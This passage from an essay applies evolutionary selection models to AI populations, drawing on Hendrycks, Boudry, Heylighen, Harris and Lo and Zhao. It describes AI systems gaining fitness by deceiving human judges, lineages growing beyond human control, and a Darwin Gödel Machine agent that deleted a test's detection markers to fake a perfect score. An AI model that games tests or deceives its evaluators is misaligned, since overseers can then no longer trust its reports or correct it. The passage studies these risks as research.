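These owners are also clear examples of the individual reading, because they have adopted growth as a means of survival while their final goals have stayed the same. But not every owner who expects to be outgrown has this reason to change. Growth may be the only way for an owner to keep what she values if larger rivals would otherwise drive her out of business, but she can let them grow if she would lose only her share of the trade and keep her customers and income.

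### What would be lost by choosing one reading?

The main advantage of the individual reading is that it can apply to an agent with no rivals and no history. It also explains why an agent would seek growth, which helps predict when the agent will stop. For example, an owner who wants money for a hospital should stop expanding once a larger firm would no longer help her build it. But such predictions require some knowledge of agents' goals and what they are willing to give up, which may be hard to get in a trade where compromises are common.

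The population reading doesn't require agents to reason well, or at all. A firm that opens new branches out of habit can gain share as easily as one with a careful plan. The population reading also allows for any number of owners who refuse to grow, and researchers can measure the difference between two groups' growth rates. But it requires rivals, lasting differences and usually a lot of time, and it is little help in predicting what a particular owner will do next.

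For the question of who will hold most of the capital in a competitive trade, the population reading is therefore the better statement. It should not replace the individual one, though, because the two describe processes that can happen together. Let s again be growth-seekers' yearly advantage, and let m be the fraction of steady capital whose owners adopt growth each year because it serves their ends. Then

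dx/dt = s·x(1 − x) + m(1 − x)

Suppose growth-seekers start with 20% of the capital. They reach half in about 46 years if they have a 3-point advantage and no one changes aims. If they have no advantage but 1% of steady capital moves to growth-seeking each year, they reach half in about 47 years. With both, they reach it in 23 years. Someone who accepted only one of the readings would expect the shift to take about twice as long as it does when both apply.

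## Do AI systems form populations in which this can happen?

Instrumental convergence began as a claim about AI systems, but the population reading applies to them only if they differ in how far they seek growth, keep those differences, and multiply at different rates because of them. Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) gave the first full argument that competition will favour self-interested AI. He argues that natural selection acts on any systems that compete and vary, and that species that are selfish toward other species usually have an advantage over those that help them. The philosopher Maarten Boudry summarises this scenario in *The Selfish Machine* (2025), where he says the selection comes from the race among companies and armed forces to build AI. Hendrycks concludes that the most successful AI agents will probably have undesirable traits, and that humanity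 could lose control of its future if those agents are also more intelligent than people.

An AI system can spread without wanting to. In his slides for *Introduction to ML Safety* (2024), Hendrycks notes that an AI system's fitness can rise when someone turns it on, when it gains users, or when it chooses more competitive strategies. Only the last involves anything like an aim. An assistant that gains a million users may have grown without seeking to, like the baker beside the new housing estate.

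The word "selfish" has a broad meaning in this argument. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, defines selfish traits as those that "expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans". One example is an AI system that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable AI, which leaves people with less control over how the new systems work. A system could do this just because its users asked for better software. By this definition, selfish systems always gain influence, but whether systems with selfish *aims* do is still an open question.

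### Livestock or wildlife?

In their journal article *The Selfish Machine* (2025), which shares its title with the essay, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's three conditions but deny that selfish AI follows. They borrow Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and argue that it becomes less Darwinian as people with foresight direct it more. On this view, AI systems are more like livestock than wildlife. The abstract of Boudry's Foresight Institute talk, *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, gives the example of dogs, which people bred to be friendly and obedient. Developers and customers could likewise choose helpful, unaggressive AI systems, even in a ruthless market. Boudry writes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that "everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls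 reproduction."

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that AI systems have no drive toward survival or growth. Living things have such drives because they must constantly rebuild themselves, and because their ancestors competed for resources. If a data centre loses power, the AI system stops, and the staff restore the supply. People keep technologies that serve their goals, so selection favours useful AI systems. Heylighen expects this selection to make them submissive, so that they flatter their users instead of competing with them.

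These replies show that selection need not produce selfishness. A trait can help its bearer multiply by benefiting someone else. Chickens do not seek growth, but they are the most numerous birds on Earth because people like to eat them.

Selection for usefulness can still favor growth-seeking, because users may want growth. An ambitious bakery owner would prefer an AI agent that looks for new sites, customers and loans over one that only keeps the current bakery running. If ambitious owners' capital grows faster than other people's, such agents will manage a rising share of all capital. They would still be growth-seeking, even if they sought growth only as a means to their users' ends.

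Users can also favour traits that harm them. Heylighen reports that chatbots have encouraged some users' delusions, and even suicide, by agreeing with whatever the users said. Competition also limits what developers can choose, since one who prefers a cautious system may lose customers to one who sells a bolder system. People could therefore control every act of copying without anyone controlling how the population changes overall.

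### When AI systems design their successors

Breeding works because offspring resemble their parents, but in Harris's model, AI systems design their own successors, which may have little in common with them. The model arranges all possible programs in a branching tree, where each program leads to the successors it might design and no branch leads back to an earlier program. People set a program's fitness by deciding how much computing power to give its descendants, but they don't control which successors it proposes.

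Average fitness need not rise in this model. Suppose two programs have equal shares of the population and fitnesses of 3 and 1, so the average is 2. Selection alone would raise the average to 2.5, because three-quarters of the next generation descends from the fitter program. But if all the fitter program's successors have a fitness of only 1, the within-member term of the Price equation is −1.5 and the average falls to 1. Harris gives a simpler case, a single line of programs in which each designs exactly one successor. Fitness can fall toward zero along this line, and selection can't prevent it because there are no rival programs.

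Long-run success therefore depends on a program's whole line of descendants. Harris measures this success by the "lineage exponent", the average factor by which the line multiplies per generation over a very long time. A program with low fitness today can still succeed if its successors are good at designing successors.

Harris restores the upward tendency with a condition he calls "η-locking". Every program must have at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness as the original and only makes copies of itself. Harris proves that if there is also a limit to the fitness programs can reach, average fitness converges to that limit.

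Suppose η is 10% and the population starts with one program of fitness 3. A tenth of its descendants are locked copies, and the rest are poor designs with a fitness of 1, as are all their descendants. After one generation, average fitness drops from 3 to 1.2. But the locked copies triple in each generation while the poor designs only replace themselves, so the locked copies' share rises from 10% to 25%, 50%, 75% and then 90%. By the fifth generation, average fitness has recovered to 2.8.

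Locking works because it makes traits persist. Harris proves that locked programs eventually make up almost the entire population, so in the long run hardly any member differs from its parent, which is the case the replicator equation describes. He also tries a weaker condition, that every program has at least a chance η of designing a successor no less fit than itself. This guarantees only that the population's long-run growth factor is at least η times the highest reachable fitness. With the numbers above, that minimum is 0.3, so the population could shrink by 70% each generation.

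Programs can gain fitness from qualities that don't make them useful. Harris considers programs whose fitness is the sum of genuine capability and skill at deceiving their human judges. If programs pass on the two qualities independently, and the locking condition holds, selection drives both to their highest reachable levels. The proof holds whatever the second quality is, so growth-seeking would spread in the same way if it won a program extra computing power. It would tend to disappear if people gave less computing power to programs that showed it. Harris suggests that automatic tests could remove the reward for deceiving human judges, although programs might still exploit flaws in the tests.

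The model leaves out communication and alliances between AI systems. It also assumes that no program combines code from two earlier ones, though real programs routinely do.

### How long would selection take?

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao ask how quickly a population adjusts when its surroundings change. Each individual takes one of two actions and reproduces only if that action suits the generation's conditions. Because everyone faces the same conditions, the fastest-growing type takes each action with a probability equal to the share of generations in which that action succeeds, as Brennan and Lo found for shared risk. In the numerical example, the first action succeeds in 40% of generations until a permanent change raises this to 60%. One individual in 10,000 already takes the first action 60% of the time, while the rest take it 40% of the time.

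Lo and Zhao compare three ways of adapting. With selection only, neither type ever changes its behaviour. With inherited learning, each generation of the majority closes a tenth of the gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour, and passes the improvement on. With self-directed search, the majority tries out one or more random improvements, keeps the one that an outside evaluator ranks best, and then learns as before. The table shows how many generations the population needs, on average, to recover most of the growth it lost when conditions changed.

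| Lost growth recovered | Selection only | Inherited learning | Search, one trial | Search, ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 99.9% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Selection alone is slow here because of the seed penalty, the extra time the adapted type needs to spread when it starts rare. This delay can be arbitrarily long. The adapted type's advantage is about 8% a generation, so making it ten times rarer at the start adds about 28 generations. The model has no mutation, so selection alone never produces the right behaviour if no member starts with it, but learning still can.

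If an AI generation lasts between three months and a year, 145 generations would take 36 to 145 years, and 22 generations would take 5.5 to 22 years.

When members can learn, nearly all the improvement falls in the within-member term. The adapted type loses its advantage as the majority catches up, so its share typically rises only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5 in 10,000. The faster AI systems can change themselves, the less a population shifts through selection among fixed types.

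Selection matters again if the learners aim at the wrong target. More search then only brings them to the wrong behaviour sooner, while the adapted type, the few individuals with the best behaviour, slowly outgrows them. If the learners settled on taking the first action 55% of the time instead of 60%, the adapted type's advantage would be only about 0.5% a generation, and it would need about 1,800 generations to grow from 1 in 10,000 to half the population.

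### When does selection favour helping people?

The previous example has a fixed environment and no people. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask when selection would favour AI systems that help people over systems that only replicate. They count AI by "instances", each a fixed amount of computing power that runs one copy of a standard model. In each cycle of training and deployment, an instance either spends all its resources on producing more instances or gives up a fraction of them to provide a service to people. How often an instance helps is its policy, and instances that share a policy, such as those of one model family, form a lineage.

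Selection favours helping only if people direct their support to the instances that help. General goodwill toward AI gives helpful systems no advantage over others. If helpful systems make people richer, and people then spend more on AI of every kind, lineages that only replicate get the same benefit without putting effort into helping.

One way to do this is to give helpful instances extra money, hardware or data in ordinary times. If helping takes up 10% of an instance's resources and people can always tell which instances help, a reward of 10% is enough for selection to favour lineages that always help. If people direct the reward correctly only 95% of the time, the reward must be about 11%.

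People can also support helpful systems after a disaster. Sometimes a fault in shared software or hardware disables a whole lineage at once, and people choose which instances to restore. Helping is then a slight disadvantage in normal cycles but an advantage when the whole lineage is in trouble. Because the whole lineage shares the risk, selection can favour a mixture of helping and replicating.

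If restoration is the only reward, the share of instances that help in the fastest-growing lineage is

**p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)k/(2s − 1)**

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is above one. Here p is the chance of a disaster in each cycle and c is the cost of helping. The accuracy s, which must be above one half, is the chance that people restore a helpful instance, while they restore an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. The last quantity, k, is the lineage's capacity to restore itself, as a fraction of what people can do for it. The table uses a 2% chance of disaster and a 10% cost of helping.

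| People's accuracy | Capacity for self-restoration, relative to people's | Favoured share of helping |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 14.6% |
| 100% | 10% | 10.2% |
| 95% | 10% | 3.7% |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 25% | 0 |

Selection favours helping at most a fifth of the time, even under ideal conditions. Lo and Zhao note that this limit depends on the length of a cycle, because p and c are both measured per cycle.

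The advantage of helping disappears if people are too inaccurate or if AI systems can restore themselves well enough. Lineages may invest in their own recovery, and once a dollar spent on this buys more protection than a dollar spent helping people, selection switches abruptly to self-reliance. Growth in the number of instances can have the same effect without any new technology, because people have to divide a limited capacity for restoration among more instances. A lineage that starts with 2% of people's capacity would pass the limit of about 20% once the AI population had grown a little more than tenfold. If AI systems can keep growing without human support, helping then disappears permanently.

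People may also stop checking which systems help, since checking takes effort and everyone enjoys the benefits. Lo and Zhao treat checking as an inherited trait. People who check have fewer descendants than those who don't, unless enough people already check and those who check gain enough from helpful AI that others don't. The assumption that checking is inherited seems the least convincing part of the model, because laws, prices and habits can change how people treat AI within a few years, long before differences in family size matter.

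In this model, ordinary payments protect people better than rescue after disasters does, and customers already pay for AI that they find useful. This only partly supports Heylighen's argument, because customers reward what is good for them, while the service in the model benefits people in general.

### Whose goals stay the same?

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates 512 users. Each user chooses Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini as an AI assistant and tells it to act either selfishly or for the good of the group. Before the simulation, the researchers had each model write 512 strategies for each attitude in each of three games. Depending on the game, players decide whether to pay into a fund that benefits everyone, whether to help avert a disaster, or how heavily to harvest a shared resource.

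After several games, each user compares payoffs with a random peer and may copy that peer's model and attitude. Users are more likely to copy peers who did better, but the chance of copying always stays between 27% and 73%. Users who switch receive a new strategy from the stock for that model and attitude. The models and their strategies never change. The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, with welfare on a scale from the worst possible total payoff (0%) to the best (100%).

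| Game | Users choosing "for the group", groups of 4 | Users choosing "for the group", groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fund | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Averting a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

In large groups, selfish assistants took over in all three games, which left the users as a whole much worse off. GPT with selfish instructions ended with 65% of users in the fund game and 80% in the disaster game. Small groups did better, probably because a group of four sometimes consists entirely of cooperative assistants, whose high payoffs then attract imitators.

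A selfish assistant in this experiment favours its user's payoff, which isn't the same as seeking growth. The simulation also leaves out brand loyalty and switching costs, so it can't predict what real users will do. But whether any member has changed depends on what we count as a member, as with the company and its two divisions.

Suppose half of the 512 users start with selfish assistants, and 128 of the others switch to them. The selfish share rises from 50% to 75%. If the members are types of assistant, measured by how many users each has, the selfish type has a fitness of 384/256 = 1.5 and the other type has a fitness of 128/256 = 0.5. The selection term is +25 points and the within-member term is zero, because neither type has changed. If the members are users, each has a fitness of 1 because they all remain, so the selection term is zero and the within-member term is +25 points. Both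 descriptions are correct, but it is only true that no member's goals changed when the members are types of assistant.

A similar choice arises when a developer replaces one version of a model with another that behaves differently. The product has changed, but in a population of versions, one member has left and another has entered. Even training can count as selection at a lower level. In reinforcement learning, a model becomes more likely to repeat responses that earn a reward. Heylighen describes this as a kind of trial and error that keeps successful responses and discards the rest.

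### Which conditions do current AI systems meet?

AI systems differ from one another. When Willis and colleagues asked for strategies that served the group in the shared-fund game, Gemini's strategies cooperated 39% of the time, compared with 68% for Claude's and 67% for GPT's. This shows that dispositions like cooperativeness can vary between systems, but not how much growth-seeking varies.

Whether the differences last depends on whether the unit is a copy of a model or a new version. A copy has the same learned parameters as the original, so it preserves a disposition more faithfully than any heir to a family firm. A new version may not preserve it, because its dispositions depend on how the developer trains it. If versions last only two cycles, a type that starts with 5% of users must more than quadruple its numbers relative to its rivals in each cycle to reach half before it is replaced,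 which is possible for software but not for a bakery.

The remaining condition, that growth-seeking makes a system multiply faster, is the most doubtful. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows how much this depends on what the environment rewards. In the paper's model, agents that always put the task first thrive in a test environment that rewards only finished tasks. In an environment that sometimes rewards good conduct instead, their whole lineage dies out the first time it does so. Growth-seeking could likewise help an AI system spread among ambitious companies but lead a cautious regulator to shut it down.

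For now, people largely decide an AI system's fitness, through what developers train and run, what customers buy and what governments allow. But they don't always get the traits they intend. Lo and Zhao describe the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code and the versions that score well become the basis for later ones. One descendant achieved a perfect score without solving the problem that the people who chose the test cared about. It removed the markers that the test used to detect when an agent had falsely claimed to use a tool.

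An AI system also rarely owns the computing power it runs on. Even if growth-seeking assistants came to run on most of the world's computers, the companies that own those computers would still own them and could switch the assistants off. The population reading would apply to AI systems much more directly if they could earn money, keep it and buy their own computing power. Their growth would then depend on how much they earned, reinvested and lost, as it does for firms.
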